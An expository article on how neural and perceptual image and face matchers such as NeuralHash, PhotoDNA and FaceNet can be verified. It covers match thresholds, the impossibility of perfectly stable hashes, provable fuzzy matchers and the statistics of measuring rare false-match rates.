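# Verifying neural fuzzy matchers: what proofs, tests and attacks can and cannot establish

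## What a neural matcher does and what verifying it would mean

A neural fuzzy matcher uses a deep neural network to judge whether two inputs count as the same thing despite small differences. The inputs may be two photographs, two pictures of a face or two recordings of a voice. Online platforms use fuzzy matchers, neural or not, to recognise new copies of images already identified as illegal. Search engines use them to find near-duplicates of a picture, and face verification systems use them to check a person against a photograph on file. Verifying a neural fuzzy matcher means gathering evidence about when its answers are right, including on untested inputs and on inputs altered to fool it.

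### Why exact comparison fails

Computers are very good at telling whether two files are identical. They usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file so that any change to the file yields an unrelated code. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who developed the image matcher PhotoDNA with Microsoft, demonstrates this in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) using MD5, an old and still common hash. The text "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" has an MD5 code beginning 7b2cc72c, while the same text with a lower-case "an" has a code beginning 6df033f2. You cannot tell from the codes that the texts are nearly the same. Changing one pixel of a photograph also produces an unrelated code. After the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video within 24 hours. Exact hashes would not have matched the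 many copies that people had refilmed, edited or spliced.

Faces and voices don't even have an original file to copy. Two photographs of the same person taken a minute apart differ in nearly every pixel, and two recordings of the same speaker saying the same word differ in timing, loudness and background noise.

Fuzzy matching tests whether two inputs are close rather than equal. The matcher turns each input into a list of numbers, computes the distance between the two lists, and declares a match if that distance does not exceed a chosen match threshold. Farid's simplest illustration uses three numbers, the average red, green and blue of a picture. His photograph of a welder has averages of (92, 88, 73). A resized or recompressed copy might have (91, 88, 73), at a distance of 1, whereas his photograph of a sunflower, at (155, 153, 17), is about 106 away. Any threshold between those distances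 sorts these three pictures correctly. This method would quickly fail on a larger collection, since shuffling a picture's pixels doesn't change its averages. A matcher's accuracy therefore depends mostly on which numbers it computes. In a neural matcher, a trained network computes them, and the list is called the input's embedding.

### One photograph through NeuralHash

Apple announced its matcher NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan, later withdrawn, to find known child sexual abuse material among photographs being uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, a short code meant to be equal or close for images that look alike to people. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) sets the stricter aim that similar images should get the same hash, so that a photograph keeps its hash after slight cropping, resizing or conversion to black and white.

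Apple installed the matcher on its customers' devices, so outsiders could analyze it. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and described its stages in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash* (2022).

The program first resizes the photograph to 360 by 360 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 388,800 numbers. The network is convolutional, which means its layers repeatedly combine the values of neighbouring pixels, using weights set in training. The layers reduce the picture to an embedding of 128 numbers.

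A second stage converts the embedding into bits. One can picture the embedding as an arrow in a space of 128 dimensions. A hyperplane through the origin cuts that space in two, much as a straight line through the centre of a page cuts the page in two, and NeuralHash has 96 of them, all fixed in advance. For each hyperplane the program computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers and keeps only its sign. Writing z for the embedding and b₁ to b₉₆ for the vectors that define the hyperplanes, the rule is:

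hᵢ = 1 if bᵢ · z ≥ 0, and hᵢ = 0 otherwise.

In an illustration by Hintersdorf and colleagues, the sums 20.54, 9.33, 8.81, −7.33 and 5.37 become the bits 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The full hash has 96 bits.

This step gives similar pictures similar hashes because a hyperplane separates two embeddings only if it passes between them, which is unlikely when the angle between them is small. For a randomly drawn hyperplane, the chance is the angle divided by 180 degrees. On average, two embeddings at right angles would differ in about 48 of the 96 bits, and two embeddings five degrees apart would differ in fewer than three. But Apple wanted versions of the same photograph to have identical hashes, and the chance that 96 independent random hyperplanes all miss a five-degree gap is only about 7 per cent. At one degree it is about 59 per cent. NeuralHash's hyperplanes are fixed, so these figures illustrate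 the geometry and do not measure Apple's system. For the hashes to match, the network has to map every acceptable version of a photograph to almost exactly the same direction.

Bits flip most easily when their sums are close to zero. A sum of 20.54 can shift a good deal without changing its bit, but an edit that nobody would notice may change the sign of a sum of 0.01. The software that runs the network can also change a bit. When Hintersdorf and colleagues hashed 100,000 images with two conversions of the same extracted network, the results differed in one bit of one hash. That is excellent agreement, but a strict test for equality would miss a match if even one bit differed.

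The last stage compares the new hash with the hashes of known images. Apple's design did this under encryption, which kept the result hidden from the device. Researchers who study NeuralHash outside that design often count the bits in which two hashes differ (the Hamming distance), and a match threshold of zero then requires the hashes to be identical. Apple (2021), *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, instead uses "match threshold" for the number of matching photographs, initially 30, that an account had to accumulate before Apple could examine any of them.

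### PhotoDNA and face verification

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2009, does a similar job without a neural network. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, groups it with the hashes that divide an image into squares and compute a number or two for each. A simpler hash of this kind in the report shrinks a picture to a small grey version, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average of all the squares and 0 for each darker one, giving a 25-bit code. PhotoDNA instead uses the strength of the edges in each square and produces a much longer code of 1,152 bits. Two versions of a photograph normally get similar but not identical codes, so PhotoDNA needs a threshold above zero.

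Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA's exact algorithm. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. In this function, the hash depends only on the sum of the red, green and blue values at each pixel, so it treats a pure red pixel and an equally strong pure blue one as the same. A person can prove this weakness by hand for every image, using only the formula.

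In face verification the matcher can skip the conversion to bits and compare embeddings directly. FaceNet, a Google system from 2015, is an early and influential example. The network of Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, turns a cropped picture of a face into 128 numbers and scales them so that the vector has length 1. The squared distance between any two faces then lies between 0 and 4. The researchers trained the network on triplets: an anchor picture a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of someone else. With f(x) for the embedding of picture x, training adjusted the weights so as to bring about

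‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

where the margin α was 0.2. The anchor should lie closer to the same person than to the stranger, with some room to spare. Nothing in this condition mentions eyes or noses, or how to discount a shadow. The network acquires whatever features happen to reduce the violations over more than 100 million training pictures.

The image matchers detect copies of a picture, while the face matcher checks whether two pictures show the same person. Ofcom points out that under perceptual hashing, two very different pictures of one hamburger should not match, but two similar pictures of different hamburgers may. A face verifier has to accept quite different pictures of the same person and reject very similar pictures of different people.

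### Moving the match threshold

A matcher makes a false match when it labels two different things as the same, and a false non-match when it labels two versions of the same thing as different. In an invented example, a face matcher computes a squared distance for each of twelve pairs of pictures. Six pairs each show one person, and their squared distances are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The other six each show two people, and their squared distances are 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.4.

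| Match threshold | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| 1.1 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 1.5 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because one pair of strangers, at a distance of 1.0, is closer together than two of the genuine pairs. Only a network that produces different distances could fix this. In an illustration from the FaceNet paper, a threshold of 1.1 happens to sort every pair correctly across changes of light and pose, but the illustration shows only a handful of pairs.

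Real matchers follow the same pattern. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) describes it through two distributions of distances. Hashes of unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, and hashes of an image and its variants should differ in almost none. Where the tails of the two distributions overlap, any threshold produces errors. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that raising PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 on a collection of celebrity faces increased the false matches from 1 to 32 and lowered the share of missed duplicates from 24.1 to 17.8 per cent.

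The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. A platform that sends every match to a human reviewer can tolerate more false matches than a lock that opens on any match. If the threshold is fixed at zero, as in Apple's stated aim, the operator can't adjust it, and the balance between the errors depends on the network and the hyperplanes.

### Accidents, attacks and access

A natural collision is a false match between inputs that nobody altered to produce it. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports two pairs of different pictures with identical NeuralHash codes in ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs. A crafted collision is a false match that somebody produces by deliberately altering an input, for instance by adjusting a harmless picture until its hash equals that of a banned one. Evasion means altering an input to cause a false non-match, so that a banned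 picture gets past the matcher.

Accidents and attacks need different tests. How often natural collisions occur depends on which photographs people take and share. Crafted collisions and evasion depend on how hard an attacker tries and what they can see of the matcher.

In white-box testing, the tester has full access to the network's weights and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would shift the embedding. The tester uses this calculation to decide how to alter the picture, and can repeat the process until the hash changes as desired. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the outputs for chosen inputs, which may be hashes or just "match" or "no match". Black-box methods can be as simple as mirroring a photograph in an image editor and hoping that the matcher will miss it, which requires no knowledge of the network.

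Secrecy offers a matcher limited protection. Because Apple chose to run NeuralHash on customers' devices, anyone able to extract the files had white-box access to it. PhotoDNA was a black box to outside researchers, who ran leaked code without knowing its mathematics, until Deryck and colleagues worked out an equivalent function.

### Proofs, samples and searches

Even an inspector who can see all of a neural matcher's arithmetic usually has to run the matcher, or analyse it with another program, to find out how it treats a new photograph. One version of FaceNet, for example, has 140 million learned weights, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "ignore shadows" that the inspector could read and judge.

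The most familiar form of evidence is an estimate from a sample. Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not abuse material with a database of hashes of known abuse images and counted three false matches. This count gives an estimate of how often the matcher errs on photographs of that kind. Apple used it, with a safety margin, to put the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. The estimate applies to other photographs only to the extent that they resemble the sample. It also provides very little evidence about crafted collisions, because an attacker does not pick pictures at random.

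A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, but it cannot cover everything. The 96 bits of NeuralHash allow about 8 × 10²⁸ different codes, while the 388,800 pixel values of a resized photograph, with 256 levels each, allow roughly 10 to the power of 936,000 different images. Some pictures that look nothing alike must therefore share a code, and no theorem can say otherwise. What a proof can do is guarantee something about a limited region around one image x. In symbols, for a matcher with distance d and match threshold t, the guarantee might read:

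d(f(x′), f(x)) ≤ t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here r is the perturbation radius, the largest change the proof covers, and the double bars stand for a stated way of measuring the change. The guarantee is called a certified bound. It covers every alteration within the radius, including those nobody has thought of, so it holds against deliberate attacks as well as accidental changes. But a slight crop can shift the whole picture and change many pixel values at once, which may put the cropped copy far outside the radius even though a person would call it the same photograph.

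A tester looking for failures tries to find any input on which the matcher errs, by searching large collections or altering pictures step by step, and does not try to make the inputs representative. One confirmed failure proves that failures of that kind exist, but not how common they are. An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret, because the matcher may be sound in that respect, or the tester may have used a poor method or stopped too early.

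## Stating the property to be checked

Most people want a matcher to agree with human judgement. Farid describes the goal of perceptual hashing as mimicking how human vision compares the content of two pictures. He says a good hash should survive compression, colour shifts, cropping, rotation, an added logo or caption, and any other change that leaves the content essentially the same. A program can apply the edits he names, but it can't check that last condition, because nobody has written a formula that is true exactly when two pictures look the same to a person. A proof needs a formula, and even an ordinary test needs a rule for deciding which answers were wrong. Testers therefore replace human judgements of similarity with a property they can compute or count, and their results apply to that property.

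### Substitutes for human likeness

The substitute that suits proofs best is a norm ball, the set of all images within the perturbation radius of a given image. It is exact, but it needs a formula for distance, and a change that is small under one formula can be large under another. For example, a photograph resized for NeuralHash has 388,800 colour values. One edit brightens every value by one level on the scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. A second edit, made to the same original image, turns two black pixels white. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, these edits have almost the same size, about 624 and 625. Under the maximum norm, the largest change to any single value, their sizes are 1 and 255.

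Shifts and crops fall outside small balls under either norm. In an image of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes, a sideways shift of one pixel changes every value by 255. A bigger ball doesn't solve the problem, because with a radius of 128 levels under the maximum norm, the ball around every image contains the same flat grey image.

Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, used a more elaborate formula, the structural similarity index, which combines the averages, variances and covariance of the pixel values in two images. They note that the index works poorly on rotated or shifted images. This did not affect their experiment, which only blended pictures pixel by pixel, but a tester who applied the index to rotated copies would reject many that a person would accept. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel list four things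 that make pictures look alike to people: consistent colour, similar structure, preserved content and tolerance of noise. They think existing formulas capture only some of these, so they judged likeness directly by the four criteria.

Another approach is to list the edits that a matcher must tolerate. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, do this because they need a matcher as one part of a scheme for marking images. For a set 𝒯 of transformations and a small error ε, they require that

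Pr[the matcher accepts x and T(x)] ≥ 1 − ε for every image x and every T in 𝒯.

They also require that an attacker who knows the list, the image x and its embedding has at most a chance ε of producing a matching image that no listed transformation could have made from x.

A list of edits can include crops and rotations, which norm balls handle badly. But it has to specify how strong each edit can be, since tolerating a 2 per cent crop and tolerating a 60 per cent crop are different requirements. It also has to specify how edits can be combined. If it allows unlimited repetition, trimming 1 per cent from the width 69 times removes half the picture. The list also determines what counts as a false match. If it omits mirroring, a matcher that recognises a mirrored copy has, by this definition, produced a collision. For faces, no list of edits will turn a photograph of someone at twenty into one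 of the same person at thirty.

This definition is also difficult to test because its probability comes from the procedure that generates the matcher. A tester usually has one finished network, which either accepts a given photograph and its edited copy or doesn't. To get a probability, the tester has to draw photographs and edits at random from a stated collection, and ε then becomes an error rate for that collection.

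Instead of a formula, a tester can use pairs that people have labelled "same" or "different". Labelled pairs can contain any kind of variation, and with faces the label can be a recorded fact about who is in the picture. With image copies, the labels depend heavily on the instructions to the labellers. In a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified at least 4,629 images that they thought should share a hash with another. Their examples of similar pairs include identical files, a picture with a different filter, and two pictures in very close poses. A tester who wanted only copies of one original photograph to match would label the close poses "different", and the same matcher would then have a different error rate on the same pictures. The researchers were unsure about some pairs and did not count those collisions as errors. People can label only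 some of the possible pairs, so labels can support an estimate but not a guarantee about every image.

### Why similar images cannot always share a hash

Apple intended NeuralHash to give similar images the same hash. Even a very weak version of this property is impossible if it has to hold for every image.

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Changing every value by at most one level is about the mildest edit there is, and Fairoze and colleagues use it as a premise in one of their proofs: such a change, they write, cannot visibly alter an image with clear content. So it seems safe to require of a hash h that

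h(u) = h(v) whenever no value differs by more than 1 between images u and v.

Now take any two images x and y of the same size, say a welder and a sunflower. Starting from x, move every value that differs from the corresponding value in y one level towards it, and leave the rest alone. A pixel that starts at (12, 200, 90) and has to reach (15, 198, 90) goes through (13, 199, 90) and (14, 198, 90) on the way. Repeat this for the whole image until it equals y. No value has more than 255 levels to travel, so the process takes at most 255 steps:

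x = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = y, with n ≤ 255.

Neighbours in this chain differ by at most one level in any value, so the requirement gives h(x₀) = h(x₁), h(x₁) = h(x₂), and so on to the end. Therefore h(x) = h(y). Since x and y could be any images of that size, all images of that size have the same hash. A matcher that used this hash would never miss a copy, but it would also match the image of the welder with the image of the sunflower.

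The trouble is that likeness, unlike equality, does not carry over from one link to the next. Every picture in the chain looks the same as its neighbours, but the first and last look nothing alike. The same pattern appears in the philosophical paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

The hash in Fairoze and colleagues' proof shows how a working hash avoids the trap. It halves every colour value and rounds down. Changing a value from 100 to 101 leaves the hash the same, but changing it from 101 to 102 alters the hash, although both changes are equally invisible. This doesn't break their scheme, because the scheme hides its mark only in the last binary digit of each value, and changing that digit never affects the hash.

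The specification that Bhatia and Meng wrote for NeuralHash has this problem. They call two images similar if a chosen distance between them is at most ε, and they require equal hashes for every similar pair and different hashes for every dissimilar pair. If the distance is the maximum norm and ε is at least one level, the chain argument leaves only the constant hash, which violates the second requirement if any two images are dissimilar. Other distances lead to the same contradiction whenever a series of steps, each no longer than ε, connects two dissimilar images. Their idealised hash gives a new image the code of an earlier image it resembles, or a random code if it resembles none. But a new image may resemble two earlier images that don't resemble each other, and the rule then assigns it two different codes.

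The argument could fail if the requirement covered only natural photographs, because the images in the middle of the chain are not photographs anybody would take. They are mixtures in which some pixels have reached their sunflower values and others are still changing. But restricting the requirement in this way needs a formal definition of a natural photograph, which is no easier to write than a definition of looking the same. The restriction also gives no protection against attackers, who can submit any image. The argument still allows a claim about rates, for example that 99 per cent of the photographs in some collection keep their hash after a particular crop.

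### The boundary of a threshold matcher

A matcher with a threshold above zero doesn't have to give similar images equal hashes. The distance from a reference picture r's embedding can, without contradiction, grow a little at each step along a chain from r to an unrelated picture y until it is well above the threshold.

But the matcher gives only two answers. It accepts r, at distance 0, and rejects y, so the chain must contain a first image that it rejects, just after one that it accepts. These two neighbours differ by at most one level in every value. So every matcher that accepts r and rejects even one other image of the same size gives different answers to some pair of images that no person could tell apart. Better training can only change which pairs these are.

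How much this matters depends on where the boundary lies. For example, r might show a dog. If the verdict changes when the picture has become a murky blend of dog and sunflower, either answer is acceptable. If it changes after two steps, the matcher has rejected a picture that looks exactly like the original dog.

A specification therefore should not require the verdict to stay the same under every invisible change. It can instead leave a gap. Let δ measure how far an image has moved from the reference, and choose two limits, a and b, with a smaller than b. The matcher must accept when δ is at most a, must reject when δ is at least b, and may give either answer in between. If the gap is wider than a single step, the chain argument no longer rules the specification out. Pictures on which people disagree can also sensibly be placed in the gap. Proofs over norm balls address the inner part of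 such a specification, around particular pictures the tester has chosen.

### Fuzzy matchers that come with proofs

For some kinds of data, the desired property is already a formula. For example, nobody disputes how to compute the Hamming distance between two bit strings. Cryptographers have built fuzzy matchers for this distance and proved that they work.

Elette Boyle, Rio LaVigne and Vinod Vaikuntanathan introduced robust property-preserving hashes in 2019. Such a hash compresses long strings into short digests, and a second procedure determines from two digests alone whether the original strings have a particular relation. In 2021 Nils Fleischhacker and Mark Simkin constructed one for testing whether two strings differ in at least t positions. Their hash gives the right answer with overwhelming probability even when an attacker studies the hash function before choosing both strings. The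 proof assumes that the attacker cannot solve an algebraic problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

This matcher also has a boundary, between pairs of strings that differ in t − 1 positions and pairs that differ in t. Flipping a single bit can move a pair across it and change the verdict. Here that change is correct, because the definition puts the boundary in the same place.

Fuzzy extractors, which Yevgeniy Dodis, Leonid Reyzin and Adam Smith introduced in 2004, solve a related problem. They derive the same secret key from repeated noisy readings of something like a fingerprint. One of the main constructions uses an error-correcting code. A toy three-bit version has two codewords, 000 and 111. At enrolment the reading is 101, and the system picks a codeword at random, say 111. It stores the helper string 010, which marks the position where the two differ. Later the sensor produces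 100, with one bit wrong. Flipping the marked bit gives 110. The nearest codeword is 111, and flipping the marked bit of that codeword recovers the original reading, 101. The system can then compute the key from the recovered reading.

Checking all three possible one-bit errors shows that this works for each of them. It fails with two wrong bits. For example, the reading 110 combines with the helper to give 100, whose nearest codeword is 000, so the system recovers 010 instead of 101. Real systems use much longer codes, but the guarantee has the same form. Every reading within t bits of the enrolled one yields the same key, and the guarantee doesn't cover readings that differ by more than t bits.

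The guarantee is consistent with the chain argument even though nearby inputs produce identical outputs. The helper string belongs to one enrolled reading, so the guarantee covers a ball around that reading and does not require every pair of neighbouring strings to agree. The drawback is that the helper reveals some information about the reading. In the toy example, anybody who sees the helper 010 knows that the reading was either 010 or 101. The security proof therefore requires readings that remain hard to guess after such a leak.

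None of this makes a picture matcher provably right, because the Hamming distance between two image files has little to do with how similar the images look. In binary, brightness 127 is 01111111 and brightness 128 is 10000000, so a change too small to see flips all eight bits. Changing black (0) to middle grey (128) flips only one. Shifting the picture slightly can also change bits almost everywhere.

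An engineer could use these tools on the output of a neural network, such as the 96 bits of NeuralHash. The proof would then cover the comparison of the codes, but not whether the network gives two copies of a photograph nearby codes. Fairoze and colleagues faced this limit with their watermark. They proved that the scheme works if its parts do, including a robust embedding of the kind defined above. They then examined leading embedding models and found that attackers could force the embeddings of different images to collide.

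### Claims that a test could refute

Since nobody can prove visual likeness from a formula, most claims about matchers are claims about rates. "This matcher is 99.9 per cent accurate" is too vague to test. A claim that a tester could refute would look more like this:

*Among photographs that users upload to this service in March without trying to fool the matcher, at a match threshold of 150 and against a database of one million hashes, fewer than 1 in 100,000 photographs falsely match any entry.*

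Every part of that sentence affects the number. The population matters because some subjects are harder to tell apart than others: Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found NeuralHash collisions among celebrity faces and none in an equally large collection of pictures without people. Raising the threshold or enlarging the database produces more false matches. The words "without trying to fool the matcher" exclude attackers. A claim that covers attackers has to state what access they have to the matcher, how many attempts they get and how much alteration is allowed.

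A matcher that rejected everything would pass this test, so the claim must be paired with one about missed copies. That second claim must use the same threshold and specify its own population (which originals, and which edits at which strengths).

The remaining part is the unit. The claim above counts photographs, but a developer may count comparisons, because a simple experiment takes pairs of unrelated images and records how often they match. Let p be the false-match rate per comparison and M the number of entries in the database. A new photograph avoids a false match with one entry with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, it avoids a false match with all M entries with probability (1 − p)^M, so the rate per photograph is

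1 − (1 − p)^M.

With p at one in a billion and M at one million, this comes to about 0.1 per cent, or one photograph in a thousand. Farid's written testimony to a US House committee, *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2019), puts uploads to Facebook at about a billion a day. At that volume, such a matcher would falsely flag about a million pictures daily.

When M × p is small, the formula gives almost exactly M × p. The sample claim has a limit of 1 in 100,000 photographs and a million entries, so the matcher would need an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion per comparison.

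Real comparisons are not fully independent. If a database holds five versions of one picture, an upload that falsely matches one of them will probably match the others, so the false matches are concentrated on fewer uploads. The average rate per photograph can be lower than the formula gives, but it can never exceed M × p. A faster search does not change M. Farid's overview describes tree structures that find a match after checking only a small fraction of the entries, but a correct search skips only entries too far away to match.

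Some operators report error rates for still larger units. Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure was an error probability per account per year. Comparing it with an error rate per image or per comparison requires knowing how many photographs an account holds and how the errors cluster.

### The figure of 1 in 50 billion

PhotoDNA has the best-known numerical requirement in this field. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel quote it from a 2018 article by Farid, *Reining in Online Abuses*, and date it to 2008. PhotoDNA had to analyse an image in under two milliseconds, misclassify no more than one in 50 billion images as child pornography, correctly classify at least 99 per cent of child pornography images, and neither extract nor share identifiable image content.

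The two error rates lack most of the parts of a testable claim, including a match threshold, a database size and an adversary. The 99 per cent figure also needs a defined population. If it covers all abuse images, even a perfect matcher of known pictures must fail, because it cannot detect new ones. If it covers copies of known pictures, the result depends on how the copies were edited. For example, an ordinary cryptographic hash would score 100 per cent on exact copies and close to zero on recompressed ones.

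The phrase "an image" leaves the unit open as well. At a billion uploads a day, the possible readings lead to very different workloads:

| What the rate of 1 in 50 billion counts | Entries in the database | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded images | Any number | 0.02, or one every 50 days |
| Comparisons | 80,000 | About 1,600 |
| Comparisons | 1,000,000 | About 20,000 |

Whether PhotoDNA appears to meet the requirement can also depend on whether errors are measured per image or per comparison. For the single false match among the celebrity photographs at a threshold of 150, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count two images out of roughly 200,000 and report a rate of 0.001 per cent, which is hundreds of thousands of times too high. But comparing every photograph with every other takes about 20.5 billion comparisons. One error in 20.5 billion is within a factor of three of the requirement,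 and a single error is too little evidence to tell the two rates apart. At a threshold of 175, the 32 false matches come to about one in 640 million comparisons, so PhotoDNA misses the requirement in either unit.

Accounts of the requirement's origin also differ. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Microsoft, Farid and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, drew it up together for perceptual hash functions. Farid gave a different account in an interview with Neil Fairbrother for the SafeToNet Foundation, a child-safety charity (transcript in Fairbrother 2021, *Safeguarding Podcast*). He agreed that the criteria were "set up to fail" and said that they belonged to "the wrong problem". The technology companies had been trying to recognise any abuse image, including new ones. He proposed the more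 modest task of finding further copies of images that examiners had already identified, which led to PhotoDNA.

Farid was recalling events from thirteen years earlier, but his version would explain the wording. A program that recognises abuse images by their content has no database and judges each upload once, so it is natural to count its errors by how often it would "misclassify an image". If he is right, the number was a target for a kind of system that nobody built, and it was later applied to a matcher.

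The early public figures for PhotoDNA itself were different. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Farid, at a briefing the previous December, gave a detection rate of about 98 per cent and a false-positive rate of "less than one in 1 billion". The detection rate is just short of the 2008 requirement. The false-positive rate is compatible with one in 50 billion but doesn't establish it. *PhotoDNA*, an undated document from the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), puts the likelihood of a false positive at 1 in 10 billion.

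By his 2019 testimony, Farid was calling 1 in 50 billion PhotoDNA's "expected error rate", but he gave no method, unit or source for it. He compared it with the 91 per cent accuracy of a Facebook system that told broccoli from marijuana, and concluded that artificial intelligence would have to improve by nine orders of magnitude. That comparison is valid only if both rates are per image. In the interview with Fairbrother two years later, he used the figure to describe how distinct one image's signature is from another's, which sounds more like a rate per comparison.

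In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament and the Council that PhotoDNA's false positive rate was estimated at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this estimate to the 2019 testimony, which describes no test, and they know of no independent and rigorous evaluation that confirms it. Microsoft may have run tests that it never published. Without the test images, the threshold and the number of comparisons, outsiders cannot tell whether the figure was measured or is the old requirement presented as a test result.

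## Measuring error rates on ordinary inputs

To estimate a false-match rate, a tester collects pairs of inputs that show different things, runs the matcher on every pair at a fixed match threshold, and divides the number of declared matches by the number of pairs. To estimate the false non-match rate, the tester runs the matcher on pairs that show the same thing and calculates the fraction it fails to match. The false-match rates that operators want are so low that a sample of ordinary size will usually contain no false matches.

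### A benchmark with 3,000 chances to err

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark for face verification, consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs, 3,000 of them showing two different people. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, used it to test whether networks that estimate a person's age can also recognise people, and compared the results with official requirements for face verification. The US standards agency NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login devices, both set a maximum false-match rate of 0.01 per cent. The European Union's border system allows 0.05 per cent.

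A matcher with a false-match rate exactly at the 0.01 per cent limit would make an average of 0.3 false matches in 3,000 different-person pairs, and about 74 per cent of the time it would make none. A matcher with ten times that rate would still make none about 5 per cent of the time. A single false match would put the measured rate at 0.033 per cent, more than three times the limit, even if the matcher's true rate were within it. Marshalkin calls measurements at this level statistically unreliable and bases the main results on a threshold at which 1 per cent of the different-person pairs (30 pairs) match.

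When errors are rare and independent, a count of x errors has a standard error of about √x. A count of 30 is therefore uncertain by about 18 per cent, and a count of 100 by 10 per cent. To measure a false-match rate of 0.01 per cent to within 10 per cent, a tester would need about a million independent pairs of different people.

False non-match rates are much easier to measure because the limits are looser. NIST recommends a rate below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the 3,000 same-person pairs in the benchmark would produce about 150 errors, and the measured rate would have a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

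### The rule of 3/n

A tester who finds no errors can still put an upper bound on the error rate. Let p be the true rate per comparison, and suppose that the comparisons are independent. The chance that all n of them are correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5 per cent, so the tester solves

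(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no errors in n inputs. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on how likely various rates seemed before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

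For 3,000 clean pairs the bound is 0.1 per cent, ten times the NIST limit. Reaching 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 clean pairs. FIDO asks for only 80 per cent confidence, which lowers the multiplier from 3 to 1.61 and the number of pairs to about 16,000. At 95 per cent confidence, the multiplier rises to 4.7 after one error and 7.8 after three. Apple's three false matches in 100 million photographs therefore give an estimate of one in 33 million and an upper bound of about one in 13 million, provided the photographs were independent.

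Supporting the error rate attributed to PhotoDNA, one in 50 billion, would take 150 billion independent comparisons without a failure. At a million comparisons per second, the run would finish in less than two days, but if every comparison used two new images, the tester would need 300 billion images. That is every image uploaded to Facebook in 300 days, at Farid's figure of a billion a day.

### Why comparing all pairs is not enough

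A tester with only 550,000 images can make about 150 billion comparisons by pairing every image with every other, since N images form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. These comparisons are not independent, because each image takes part in 549,999 of them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one image in a million is nearly blank, that a nearly blank image falsely matches one in every 1,000 other images, and that no other false matches occur. About two random pairs in a million include a nearly blank image, so the true false-match rate is two in a billion, or one in 500 million. That is 100 times the PhotoDNA figure. In 150 billion independent comparisons, the tester would see about 300 false matches. But a collection of 550,000 images, which gives about 150 billion pairs, has a 58 per cent chance of containing no nearly blank image. The tester then sees no false matches, applies the 3/n rule, and reports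 an upper bound 100 times lower than the true rate. The average number of false matches is still about 300, but they occur in batches of about 550, one for each nearly blank image.

To use the 3/n rule safely, the tester could put each image in only one pair, which gives 275,000 comparisons and a bound of about one in 92,000. Even then, two photographs of the same person or from the same holiday are not really independent. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel made 20.5 billion comparisons with PhotoDNA, but they used 202,599 celebrity photographs, enough for only about 101,000 separate pairs. Tests for false non-matches have the same problem, because results from 1,000 cropped copies of one photograph mostly reflect how the matcher handles that photograph.

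The damage depends on how unevenly the false matches are spread. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, uses a classical result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding to calculate it. Take m images, each of a different identity (a person, a product or a landmark, for example), and compare all pairs. The variance of the measured false-match rate is

[4(m − 2)ζ₁ + 2ζ₂] / [m(m − 1)].

Here ζ₂ is the variance of a single comparison, α(1 − α) for a false-match rate α, and ζ₁ measures how much the false-match rate varies from one image to another. If every image is equally prone to false matches, ζ₁ is zero and the formula reduces to the one for independent pairs. Otherwise, in a large test, the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the second in proportion to 1/m², so the test's precision eventually depends on the number of identities rather than the number of pairs.

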